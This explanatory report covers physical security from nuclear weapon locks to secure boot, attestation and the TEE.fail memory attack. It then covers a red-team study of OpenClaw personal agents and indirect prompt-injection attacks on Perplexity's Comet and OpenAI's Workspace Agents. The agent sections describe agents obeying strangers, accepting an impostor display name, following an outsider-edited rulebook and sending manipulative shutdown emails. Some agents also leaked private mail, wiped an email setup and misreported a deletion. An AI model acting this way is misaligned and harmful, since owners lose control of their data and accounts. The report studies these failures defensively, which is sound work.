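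Wiesner's memo gave August 1964 as the completion date for the programme Kennedy chose. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US defence secretary learned that many smaller weapons still had no permissive action links. In the early 1980s, according to Anderson, about half of the US warheads in Europe still relied on four-digit code locks.

### What the lock does

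*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a permissive action link (PAL) as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Early codes had four digits, and later ones had six and then twelve. A thief could try all 10,000 four-digit codes, so later models also disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. If the limit were ten guesses, for example, the thief's chance of success would be one in a thousand with a four-digit code and one in 100 billion with a twelve-digit code.

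Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock, as a car thief does by hot-wiring the ignition. In 1961, scientists at Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, gave up on the idea of an indestructible lock and worked instead on making the weapon useless if anyone interfered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. The Department of Defense describes two mechanisms of this kind. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical parts and automatically damages or destroys them. A command disablement system lets the people guarding a weapon disable it themselves. Some US weapons lack one or both of these systems.

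According to Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), which Anderson quotes, the whole arrangement was supposed to prevent a thief who had the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from detonating it without the code. Outsiders can't test this claim because the hardware is secret.

Public documents explain what a PAL is for much better than how it works. A declassified 1961 memo by Agnew describes a prototype with a decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, which kept the arming circuits disconnected until it received the right signal. Outsiders can only guess how modern PALs connect the code to the firing sequence. One popular theory is that the code decrypts the exact timing of the detonators, so a thief who removed the lock would still lack the timings. The design is attractive because it leaves no simple switch to bypass, but no public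 document confirms the theory.

A technician who opened a weapon to replace its power supply might learn its code, so the weapons couldn't all share one code. Yet the president needed to be able to release all of them, or only a group such as the nuclear artillery in Germany, with one short message. Anderson's solution is to calculate each weapon's code from a master code with a one-way function, just as robot makers can derive a separate key for each robot. Anderson writes that US systems now use public-key cryptography for this step. A partly released 1998 survey from Sandia, another weapons laboratory, mentions only a prototype public-key PAL that had not entered service. US systems may have adopted public-key cryptography later, or they may use it elsewhere in the command system.

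### Never without authority, always when ordered

A lock that stops a soldier from launching without an order also stops one who has a genuine order but no code. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise.

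Sandia engineer Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that any part added to prevent unwanted use can also fail and stop the weapon from working after a valid order. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra safety switch in missile warheads for that reason.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for stronglinks, switches that keep electricity away from a weapon's critical parts until they receive a specific signal. They protect against fires and crashes rather than thieves, but the arithmetic is similar for a lock. Suppose that each of two independent switches has a one in a thousand chance of letting stray power through in an accident. The chance that both do is

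1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

which matches the US limit for the risk of a nuclear detonation in an accident. Now suppose that each switch opens 99.9% of the time when it should. Both open only 99.8% of the time. The second switch has made a disaster a thousand times less likely and roughly doubled the number of duds.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the right answer only if they fail independently. If each of five people had a one in ten chance of missing a mistake, and their checks were independent, all five would miss it one time in 100,000. But people check less carefully when they expect someone else to check too. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and they were missing for 36 hours. Anderson lists the failed checks. The handlers' schedule was out of date, one ground crew didn't wait for the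 inspection, and another didn't look through the glass portholes at the warheads. The control centre didn't check the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles.

The greatest weakness of a central lock is that an enemy attack could kill the people who have the codes and leave the weapons unusable. The National Security Archive (2001) published instructions in which President Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. Advance authority makes retaliation more certain, but it gives commanders the power that a lock is meant to withhold.

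Secret sharing offers a compromise. George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented this way of splitting a code in 1979, so that a group can recover it but no member can do so alone. Call the code *C*, choose a slope *a* at random, and draw the line

*y* = *C* + *a* × *x*

Each officer receives one point on the line. If the code is 5 and the slope is 3, one officer might get (1, 8) and another (2, 11). Together they can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so it starts at 5. One officer alone can draw a line from that point to any possible code. Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime, which leaves every code equally likely to someone with only one point. Anderson describes a version with a line inside a plane, in which two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could recover the code.

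A sound lock adds no protection if its code is kept next to it. Wiesner pointed out that in an emergency a commander could release the code to the American custodian, which would return the weapon to the same readiness and control as before the lock was fitted. Something similar seems to have been normal practice for Minuteman, the US land-based missile. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that its crews used the unlock code 00000000 until 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the military had told Congress this was untrue.

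Blair (2015) answered with a 1973 technical manual that gives 00000000 as the normal setting for the code switches. He added that the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. He also quotes the Air Force's history for 1977, which describes removing the enable code from the launch centres. That record is considerably stronger evidence than the denial, and it means that the code was no obstacle to the crew, whatever its digits. Retellings often confuse the panel, which unlocked the missile for launch, with a PAL inside the warhead.

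Blair traces the 1977 change to a plan to save money. The Air Force wanted fewer crews and was willing to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed a real lock to make up for the missing second person.

### From warheads to household machines

A civilian device can protect its secret keys by erasing them, since few people would buy a robot that destroyed its own motors after three wrong PINs. Engineers call this tamper response. It depends on tamper detection, such as a switch under the lid or a mesh of fine wires that breaks when someone drills through it. Tamper response backs up tamper resistance, which the glue, metal or chip design provides. Unlike tamper evidence, such as a torn seal, tamper response acts before the intruder can read the secrets.

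Erasing keys reliably takes care. Anderson reports that in tests of a control device for airborne command posts, chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion meant to destroy the device. Programmers then split each key into two parts and stored the parts more than a millimetre apart, so that no fragment of that size would hold a whole key.

FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for the hardware and software that hold cryptographic keys, sets four levels of protection. For physical security, they are roughly:

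| Level | What the hardware must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that trigger erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

A certificate covers only the module, which may be one chip in a large machine. A Level 4 chip inside a DJI Romo wouldn't have stopped DJI's server from sending strangers the robot's floor plan of the home. The higher levels also bring back the always/never problem. Sensors that must detect a break-in while the robot is switched off need their own battery, and if they are too sensitive, a fall downstairs could erase the keys and lock out the owner.

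### A chain from the chip to the latest update

An attacker with the robot in hand may ignore the keys and replace the software. Secure boot is meant to prevent this by having each program check the next before starting it:

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program that the maker built permanently into the chip, along with the maker's public key or its hash.
2. This program checks the signature on the bootloader, which prepares the rest of the system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
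3. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks the programs that move the robot.

Nothing checks the program in the chip, so a mistake there can last as long as the robot does. An attacker who changes the operating system needs a new signature from the maker. If the attacker changes the bootloader to skip that signature check, the altered bootloader fails the check that runs before it.

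Updates use the same signatures, but an attacker could still reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known security hole. The robot therefore stores a minimum version number that can only rise, and refuses to run anything older. It also needs to survive a power cut during an update. A common design keeps two copies of the software, installs the update over the one not in use, and switches to it only if it starts properly. The robot should raise the minimum version only after the new copy passes this test, because otherwise a faulty update could leave it with no working software that it is allowed to run.

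An attacker can break the chain without stealing the maker's signing key. Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog with a timeline of hardware flaws, records that in February 2025 Google found a weak hash function in AMD's signature check for microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. If an attacker can make a malicious file with the same hash as a genuine one, the genuine file's signature is valid for both.

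Secure boot also doesn't detect flaws in the manufacturer's own software. Unitree's own setup program ran strangers' text as commands, and a robot with flawless secure boot would still have started it. The checks happen at start-up, so they don't catch an intruder who takes over a running program.

### Keys that stay in the chip

Because a secure chip signs messages without releasing its private key, a thief who copies everything in the robot's ordinary memory still doesn't have the key. But an intruder who controls the robot's main processor can make the chip sign anything for as long as they stay in control. The chip can also count wrong PINs, much as a PAL counts wrong codes. The same kind of chip can hold a software agent's signing key.

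Remote attestation, in which the chip vouches for the robot's software to another device, depends on a running record. During start-up, the chip adds the hash of each program to the record before that program starts:

new record = Hash(old record + Hash(next program))

The chip lets programs add to this record but not set it, so altered software can't make itself look like the approved version. When an electronic lock wants proof, it sends the robot a fresh random number *r*, and the chip replies with

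Sign(attestation key, record + *r*)

The lock checks the signature, compares the record with a list of approved versions, and uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Altered software may still run on the robot, but the lock won't open for it. Someone has to add each legitimate software update to the list, or the lock will also reject robots that haven't been tampered with.

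Attestation matters especially in cloud computing, where the customer's software runs on a machine in someone else's building. Processors for this market have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory is encrypted. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says TEEs are meant to keep data private and unaltered, and computation correct, on servers that users don't control. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE can also sign an attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted.

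### Breaking protected memory for under $1,000

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these environments, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on processors with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to Schneier, TEE.fail works with the newer DDR5 and defeats three chipmakers' latest protections, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

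A TEE.fail attacker must place a small device between a memory module and the motherboard and also control the core of the operating system. The attack takes about three minutes. The equipment can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). Earlier research estimated that comparable equipment cost around $170,000, which would have kept out most attackers.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that the captured data can reveal cryptographic keys, including those used for attestation. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can sign a false statement that the approved software is running safely inside the TEE. The researchers showed this by running work on a graphics processor outside the protected environment and still passing the attestation for Nvidia's system.

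Intel and AMD both issued advisories. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. It cites its earlier technical paper on the product for that limit. The protection is still useful against an intruder who reaches a server only over the network. But many customers want a TEE so that they don't have to trust the company running the server, whose staff can open the machine.

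Home robots use different chips, so these attacks don't transfer to them directly, but they show how quickly an assumption about cost can become outdated. The maker of a delivery robot has less reason to rule out physical attacks, because the robot stands on the pavement without the guards and locked doors that protect a data centre.

No chip will hold out forever against a well-equipped laboratory. For an attacker who wants money, a realistic aim is to keep

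cost of the attack > number of devices it opens × value of each device to the attacker

A $1,000 attack that unlocks one $300 vacuum loses money. If the attack extracts a key that also unlocks 7,000 other vacuums, it costs about 14 cents per vacuum. Giving every device its own key can therefore improve security more than making the case harder to open.

### When the seal keeps out the owner

A pilot or guard holds a nuclear weapon, but the US government owns it and loses relatively little by sealing it against them. A home robot's holder is usually its owner, and the chip inside can't distinguish the owner opening the robot from a thief doing so.

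The strictest form of secure boot therefore leaves the maker in control of the device after the sale, because the owner can't install software that the maker hasn't signed. If the maker goes bankrupt or loses interest, known security holes stay open even if someone else has written a fix. A robot that requires attestation from each replacement part can shut out independent repair shops. The owner also can't easily find out what the robot is doing. Researchers found the apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 by examining the machine, and stronger tamper resistance would have made that harder.

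Makers can reply that a thief can use any access they leave for the owner, and that altered software can injure people. The safety argument has some force, because a humanoid with its collision detection turned off endangers visitors who never agreed to the change and who may blame the maker. But it justifies protecting the program that limits the motors more than it justifies sealing the maps, the voice software and everything else.

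The argument about thieves is weaker, because a maker can give the owner access without making theft profitable. Google's Pixel phones, for example, let owners turn off the requirement for Google's signature. The phone first erases the user's data, and afterwards it shows a warning whenever it starts. A robot could do the same and also require approval from the owner's paired phone. Nuclear weapons have a similar provision. Anderson describes a separate code that turns off a weapon's tamper protection for authorised maintenance, and the devices that store this code need protection similar to the weapon's own. A robot maker that gives owners this kind of access must likewise protect the means of access.

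Inspectors can sometimes check a device without opening it. Anderson describes sensors designed to monitor a nuclear test ban, which one country might build and another would have to trust. In one type of proposal, the builder would supply several devices and the other side would take apart a sample. If one of ten devices is rigged and the inspectors dismantle nine at random, they have a 90% chance of finding it. The working sensor would generate its keys only after both sides had sealed it, so neither could keep a copy.

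A sealed device can still leak information through messages that look harmless. In the Carter years, the US proposed moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos. Soviet sensors would report whether each silo was full, without giving its location. Some signature methods use a random number, and a rigged sensor could try different numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature encoded its silo's location. This would take about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can easily make, and the signature would still be valid. A signature method that leaves the signer no random choice prevents this. A home robot that regularly sends signed reports to its maker could hide information in the same way.

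Consumer groups could apply the sampling idea by buying robots from ordinary shops and taking them apart. Their findings would be reliable only until the next signed update, which can change every robot of that model overnight. An owner who is allowed to refuse the update can keep the version the inspectors examined, but would also keep any security holes the update would have fixed.

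## Personal agents that obeyed strangers: the "Agents of Chaos" experiment

A stranger may be able to misuse a personal software agent just by sending it a request, without tampering with hardware or stealing a key. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues, a group centred on Northeastern University, let twenty AI researchers try this on six working agents for two weeks.

### Six agents and their instruction files

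The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat and email services, a computer's files and programs, and a job scheduler. The team gave each agent its own virtual machine so that mistakes couldn't reach anyone's personal files. Each agent had 20 gigabytes of storage and unrestricted use of a shell, a text interface for running almost any command. Some also had administrator rights. Each agent had an email account, and its owner and the testers talked to it on Discord, a group chat service.

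Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira, which both belonged to Andy, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The testers focused mostly on Ash, which belonged to a researcher called Chris.

An OpenClaw agent keeps its character, operating instructions, notes about its owner and long-term memory in plain text files. OpenClaw gives the model the instruction files at every turn. The agent retains only what it wrote down from earlier conversations. It can edit all of these files, so if its owner says "always copy me on emails to the landlord", it can save that as a standing rule. It can save a stranger's request in the same way.

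OpenClaw also wakes each agent every 30 minutes to check a to-do list, and can start jobs at set times. The agents rarely used either feature unless told to, and usually asked a person for detailed instructions instead, so most of what they did began with someone's message.

### Requests from people with no authority

The agents did most of what anyone asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Natalie, a tester, got two agents she didn't own, Doug and Mira, to list, create and transfer files on Andy's server without his consent. The agents also carried out requests from people who had no connection to the lab and whom no owner had ever mentioned.

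Another tester, Aditya, got further by complaining. When Ash failed to find an email from him, he blamed it and accused it of not respecting his privacy until it apologised. The next morning he said the failure had made him late and asked for a list of his messages. Ash listed four. He then said his colleagues' emails were related to his and asked for a table of everything since the previous day, saying it would be faster to search. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subject lines. When he asked for the text as well, Ash gave him nine emails unrelated to him.

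The missing safeguard was authorisation. Discord identified the account that sent the messages, but nothing checked that account against a list of people allowed to read the mailbox. DJI's servers lacked the same kind of check, so they accepted Azdoufal's genuine login for other people's vacuums. Ash had no written rule to apply, so its language model had to decide based only on Aditya's story.

To test how Jarvis handled private data, the team invented an owner for it, a graphic designer called Danny. They planted his bank account number, US Social Security number and home address in an email thread about returned shoes, and details of his health in another email. Aditya then claimed to have an urgent project involving Danny. Jarvis refused to give him the Social Security number when he asked for it directly, but when he asked for the full emails, it sent the thread with nothing blacked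 out. After he asked it to check for anything it had missed, the list of conversations grew from six to 18.

Authorisation was missing here too. A rule that only Danny's account may read Danny's mail would have blocked both requests, however Aditya worded them. Jarvis seems to have refused only when the request named something obviously sensitive.

A filter for harmful content wouldn't have solved this. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, point out that the same command to forward an email is harmless if the owner trusts the recipient and harmful if not. A filter therefore needs information about what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts and which actions the owner has approved. Their safety system caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a test set on general crime, but only 4 of 27 attacks that used an agent against its owner. They attribute most of that gap to rules written for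 particular tools, because an ordinary language model without those rules did about equally well on both sets. That model still missed roughly 40% of the attacks on owners.

### A changed display name

Every Discord account has a permanent number, but its user can change the name that others see. One tester, whose requests Ash had already refused as suspicious, changed the account's display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account number had not changed and refused again.

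The tester then opened a new private channel with Ash, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time it accepted the tester as Chris because of the display name and the tone of the messages. It followed the tester's orders to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, change its name, and give the tester administrative access.

The missing safeguard here was authentication. The account number that exposed the impostor in the first channel was presumably also available in the second. Ash had checked it once, in a conversation that was already suspicious, but no code made Ash check it every time. Several testers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded this way.

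After the two weeks ended, Natalie used the same trick to tell Ash that "Haman Harasha", the Hebrew name for the villain of the Book of Esther, was threatening Chris and all Jews. She told it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list, so the warning reached people who knew Ash and would have ignored the same message from a stranger. Within minutes, members of the lab were asking Natalie about it. Ash also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension stopped it.

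### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

A tester called Negev, using no false name, suggested that he and the agent Ash write a "constitution" for running the Discord server, and Ash agreed. They kept the text on a public web page, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. From then on, Negev could change Ash's standing instructions by editing the page, without sending the agent anything.

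Negev added "holidays" on which Ash was supposed to follow special rules. On Agents' Security Test Day, Ash had to try to get other agents to shut down, and it sent manipulative emails to Flux. Negev also added a table of banned members with invented offences, and Ash removed people from the server, including Natalie. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the link and explained the rules, which may have given Negev a way to influence those agents too.

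When Negev told Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. After a refusal, Negev reworded the entry, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Even if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being refused, the chance of four refusals in a row would be only 1 in 16, and Negev's attempts improved as he went along.

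Ash had no rule that only its owner could add a standing instruction, and no check on whether the text had changed since Ash adopted it. OpenClaw could deal with the second problem much as robot makers do with software updates, by storing a hash of the rules the owner approved and ignoring any version that doesn't match. The owner would then have to approve every change, which is a nuisance in an agent that people like for picking up their preferences. One compromise would be to let the agent edit its notes on preferences but keep its rules about authority in a file that only the owner can change.

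### What the agents refused

Ash refused every obvious attack that a tester called Sam tried, more than 14 variants in all. Sam asked Ash to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address. Ash decoded the instructions and refused. Sam then put similar instructions in a picture, typed commands that supposedly turned off the safety settings, and wrapped requests in official-looking tags.

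Ash also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when Natalie called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter a bank account number in the stored emails, although it shared storage with the mail server and had just given Aditya those emails.

Forging an address or tampering with records is wrong whoever asks, so the agents could refuse based on the request alone. Whether to send someone a list of emails depends on who is asking and what the owner allows, which the request alone may not establish. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Ash and Jarvis, both running on Kimi, made these refusals but also gave away the emails, and the two Claude agents carried out file requests for strangers.

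Doug and Mira were harder to fool when a tester posing as Andy emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account and they should stop listening to it. Both refused and checked with the Discord account, whose user replied that he was still their creator. Shapira and colleagues call this check circular, because an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. If the story had been true, the agents would have obeyed the impostor and ignored their owner. They also rejected every other proof the tester offered, including a photograph. This keeps out impostors like the tester, but an owner who loses the account can't regain control, much as a weapon lock can stop an officer who has a genuine order but no code.

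In another test, Natalie asked both agents to move a file. Only Mira did it. When the two agents later shared summaries of their work on Discord, Doug warned that Natalie had been probing them both in the same way, and Mira said it would stop complying. The team found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

### What a verified sender would have changed

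An agent that works out who is in charge from a conversation has no authentication. Anyone can type the owner's name, sound impatient or mention a colleague, so the agent can only guess. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw's instruction files name the owner, but the model cannot verify that the owner is speaking. In practice, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully.

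An ordinary program outside the model can run the check before the agent acts. It would read the account number that Discord supplies with each message and apply the kind of permission rule that DJI's servers lacked.

The account number alone would have exposed the false Chris in any channel, but it wouldn't have stopped Aditya, who used his own name and account throughout. Stopping him required a list of what each account may do. Such a list would have made Ash less convenient to use, since Ash couldn't have sent Aditya even his own four messages unless Chris had allowed that in advance.

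The same rule would have stopped Negev from giving Ash a constitution or telling it to obey one. But if Chris himself had linked to a page that Negev could edit, every message would have come from an authorised account, and only a check on the document could have revealed Negev's edits.

An account number also doesn't protect against a stolen account, since anyone with Andy's Discord password can send messages with Andy's number. For rare and drastic actions, such as wiping the memory or handing over administrative access, the agent could require a signature from the owner's phone, as the home robot does before unlocking a door. Shapira and colleagues add that account numbers solve the problem on only one service. An agent that also takes orders by email needs a different check there, because a sender's address is easy to forge if nothing verifies it.

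### Faults that better engineering can fix

Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design. They classify the lack of a private workspace for an agent's drafts as contingent and prompt injection as fundamental, because language models mix instructions with data. They think this mixing underlies the failures involving the changed display name and the edited constitution, and expect it to remain a problem even if authentication is added.

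Their argument is strong for the constitution, because even a more capable model couldn't determine from the text alone whether the owner had approved it. It is weaker for the display name, because an ordinary program could have compared two account numbers before the model read anything. The team itself suggests writing the owner's account number into the agent's instructions as a partial remedy.

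"Agents of Chaos" also argues that the agents lack a reliable sense of their own limits. It rates the agents' actions at level 4 and their understanding at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, an agent would recognise that a task was beyond it and hand over to a person.

Natalie emailed Ash a secret and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, checked with her twice, and did it. Chris lost the use of an email connection that had taken a long time to build. Ash reported that the message was gone, but it was still on the email provider's server. When asked to monitor a file, Ash started two programs that had no instruction to stop. Doug and Mira kept files of their conversations with Natalie that grew over time, and ten emails from her with attachments of about 10 megabytes each disabled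 the mail server. These requests came from a non-owner, so an owner-only rule would have blocked them. But an owner could innocently make the same requests and suffer the same damage.

Some of the problems did not involve strangers. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. The agent Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, reproached Ash for the mistake and got it to delete names from its memory and promise to leave the server. Chris ended this with a single message telling Ash to stay.

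When Quinn's owner asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, the agent's provider, Kimi, cut the answer short with "unknown error" and gave no explanation. Checking the sender's identity could not have prevented this, because the request came from the owner and no third party was involved.

### How far the results reach

Of the ten vulnerabilities on the study's project page, all but Quinn's involved requests from people who didn't own the agent. The team had recruited people to attack the agents, so this doesn't show that hijackers are the main danger. The study also didn't try to estimate how often attacks succeed. One success is enough to show that a weakness exists, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. Ash appears in nine of the 16 cases and was the only agent to face the new-channel impersonation and constitution attacks, so we don't know whether Doug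 or Mira would have resisted them.

The team also ignored OpenClaw's security advice. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* says that one installation is for a single owner or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who don't trust each other need separate installations. By that standard, Ash did nothing unexpected when it gave Aditya the emails. Still, OpenClaw's documentation describes most failures the same way the study does: "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises owners to decide first who may talk to the agent, then limit what it can do, and assume that people can manipulate the model.

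That advice is easier to follow on a private chat channel than by email, where anyone who knows an agent's address can write to it. The team describes the agents' very broad shell access as a departure from the default settings, but the defaults are also broad. According to its documentation, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the computer without asking for approval when the owner works alone. An agent installed on a personal computer would by default also have had access to its owner's files and passwords, which the team prevented by using separate machines. Although the experiment was careless about who could talk to the agents, it limited the damage they could do more than many owners would.

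### What OpenClaw has changed

OpenClaw has since restricted agents' ability to change their own security settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that OpenClaw used to block agents from changing a list of settings. Developers added new settings faster than they updated the list, so a manipulated agent with access to the settings tool could loosen the rules for running commands, and the change would survive a restart. Since version 2026.4.23, agents can change only a few named settings. This restriction wouldn't have stopped Negev, whose link was in the agent's memory file.

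Name handling has taken longer to fix. OpenClaw lets owners list who may message an agent, and the list for Discord accepted names as well as account numbers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) describes how the software simplified names before comparing them, so two different users could match the same entry. Version 2026.2.22 began to prefer account numbers and warn owners who had listed names. A further code change, OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in*, turned off name matching on six chat services unless the owner enables a setting with "dangerous" in its name.

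Yet in June NVD (2026) recorded that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 could still admit a stranger who changed their Discord display name to match an entry on the list. OSV lists the same fault for the workplace chat service Slack, fixed in version 2026.5.3, and GitLab's *Matrix allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) describes it for Matrix. These faults were in the ordinary code that decides whose messages reach the agent, so a more careful language model wouldn't have prevented them. A developer can test for them by giving a stranger's account the owner's display name on each service and checking that its messages don't get through.

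## Personal assistants hijacked through what they read

Even if an assistant takes orders only from its owner, most of the text it reads when summarising the inbox or accepting a meeting comes from other people. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that this isn't a problem engineers can solve once and then stop working on.

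### One stream of text

Before a language model answers, the program around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and whatever the assistant has fetched into one long text. If the owner says "accept Thursday's meeting", the text includes the sender's description from the invitation. The model processes all of it as a single sequence of word fragments, also called tokens (unrelated to login tokens). Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that there is no reliable way to mark some fragments as commands and others as data.

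Developers can put labels around the invitation and train the model to ignore any instructions inside them. This makes the model less likely to obey a stranger, but the labels are also text, and the model may still follow the instructions they enclose.

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers found a reliable solution. A web shop looking up a customer sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it and sends the customer's name separately, so the database never runs what the customer typed. A language model receives its instructions and the invitation through the same input, which Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, considers a flaw in the architecture.

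Authentication can therefore show that the owner's account started the task, but not who wrote the instruction the model acted on.

### A calendar invitation and a password vault

Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms. In September 2025 Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password, whose software stores a user's logins in an encrypted vault. The partnership prompted Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security software for agents, to test what a stranger could do with the two products together. In March 2026 Zenity published two attacks, both of which used a calendar invitation with hidden instructions.

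The attacker had to get an invitation into the victim's calendar, and the victim had to ask Comet to deal with it. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* calls this a "zero-click" attack because, apart from making that request, the victim doesn't have to open a link or approve anything. An email, document or web page could also have carried the attacker's instructions.

In the first attack, Comet searched folders on the victim's computer, opened files and sent their contents to the researchers' server, all in under a minute. Comet raised internal safety warnings, but according to Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser*, a companion post about the files, the data had already left by the time Comet recognised the problem. Salt Labs later saw the same order of events in Manus, another AI agent. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus warned its owner about a malicious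 email after running the code inside it. Manus's makers have since fixed that flaw. Such warnings are useful to the owner afterwards, but they prevent damage only if the software waits for the warning system before it acts.

The second attack also required 1Password's browser extension to be installed and unlocked. By default, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the user in to the vault's website automatically. Signing in to 1Password from a new device requires both a password and a Secret Key, a long code created on the user's own device. This protects well against a thief using another device, but Comet was already running on the user's. It opened the vault, displayed a stored password and sent it to the researchers. In a longer version, it also changed the account's password and collected the Secret Key, which is enough to take over the account. The victim saw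 only a message that the meeting was sorted out.

Comet used three permissions that the victim had given it or left switched on: access to local files, the browser's logged-in sessions and the extension's automatic sign-in. No check outside the model compared the task with the action. An ordinary program could have blocked Comet from opening a password vault during this task, since accepting a meeting never requires it.

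Perplexity changed the browser's code to block access to the files. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the researchers got around the first version and Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. The block is on by default and works no matter how thoroughly an attacker has misled the model.

The vault has weaker protection. In November 2025, 1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product, but it published an advisory in January and added two settings. One turns off automatic sign-in, and the other makes the extension ask before it fills in a password. The question appears in a pop-up that Comet can't see, so Comet can't approve its own request. In February, Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, required confirmation for more actions and let users list websites that the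 agent may not enter. Zenity Labs considers the list the strongest of these three measures because an entry for 1Password would have stopped the whole vault attack.

When Zenity Labs published its findings, users still had to turn on both 1Password settings and fill in Perplexity's list themselves. Two-factor login would have kept the attacker from using the new account password but wouldn't have protected the passwords Comet had already read out.

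Nobody broke 1Password's encryption or login, so the company has a point. But an eight-hour default is reasonable only when the person at the keyboard is the only one who can use the browser, and it is a poor choice when software in the browser can act on instructions in strangers' invitations.

### An agent the employee never built

OpenAI's Workspace Agents let an employee create an agent by describing it in a chat. The employee normally connects it to services such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive, chooses which actions need approval, tests it and publishes it. On 23 July 2026, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) reported that a single link had been enough to do all of this for an attacker.

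Zenity Labs' *AgentForger* describes an attack that began when an employee clicked a link containing the attacker's instructions. The employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one service already connected. OpenAI's page submitted the instructions to the agent builder as though the employee had typed them. The builder then created an agent, gave it the employee's existing connections and switched off the approval normally required to send email. No new consent screen appeared because the employee had authorised those connections earlier. Even the preview mode ran the agent on real accounts.

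The agent then ran every five minutes, checked for emailed instructions from the attacker and carried them out, whether or not the employee had ChatGPT open. In Zenity Labs' tests, the agent found an export of employees' pay data and a database password that someone had posted in Slack, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. It also sent messages to colleagues under the employee's name.

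The page did not ask the employee to confirm the instructions, and the builder let those instructions change the approval settings. Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says nobody had detected any abuse.

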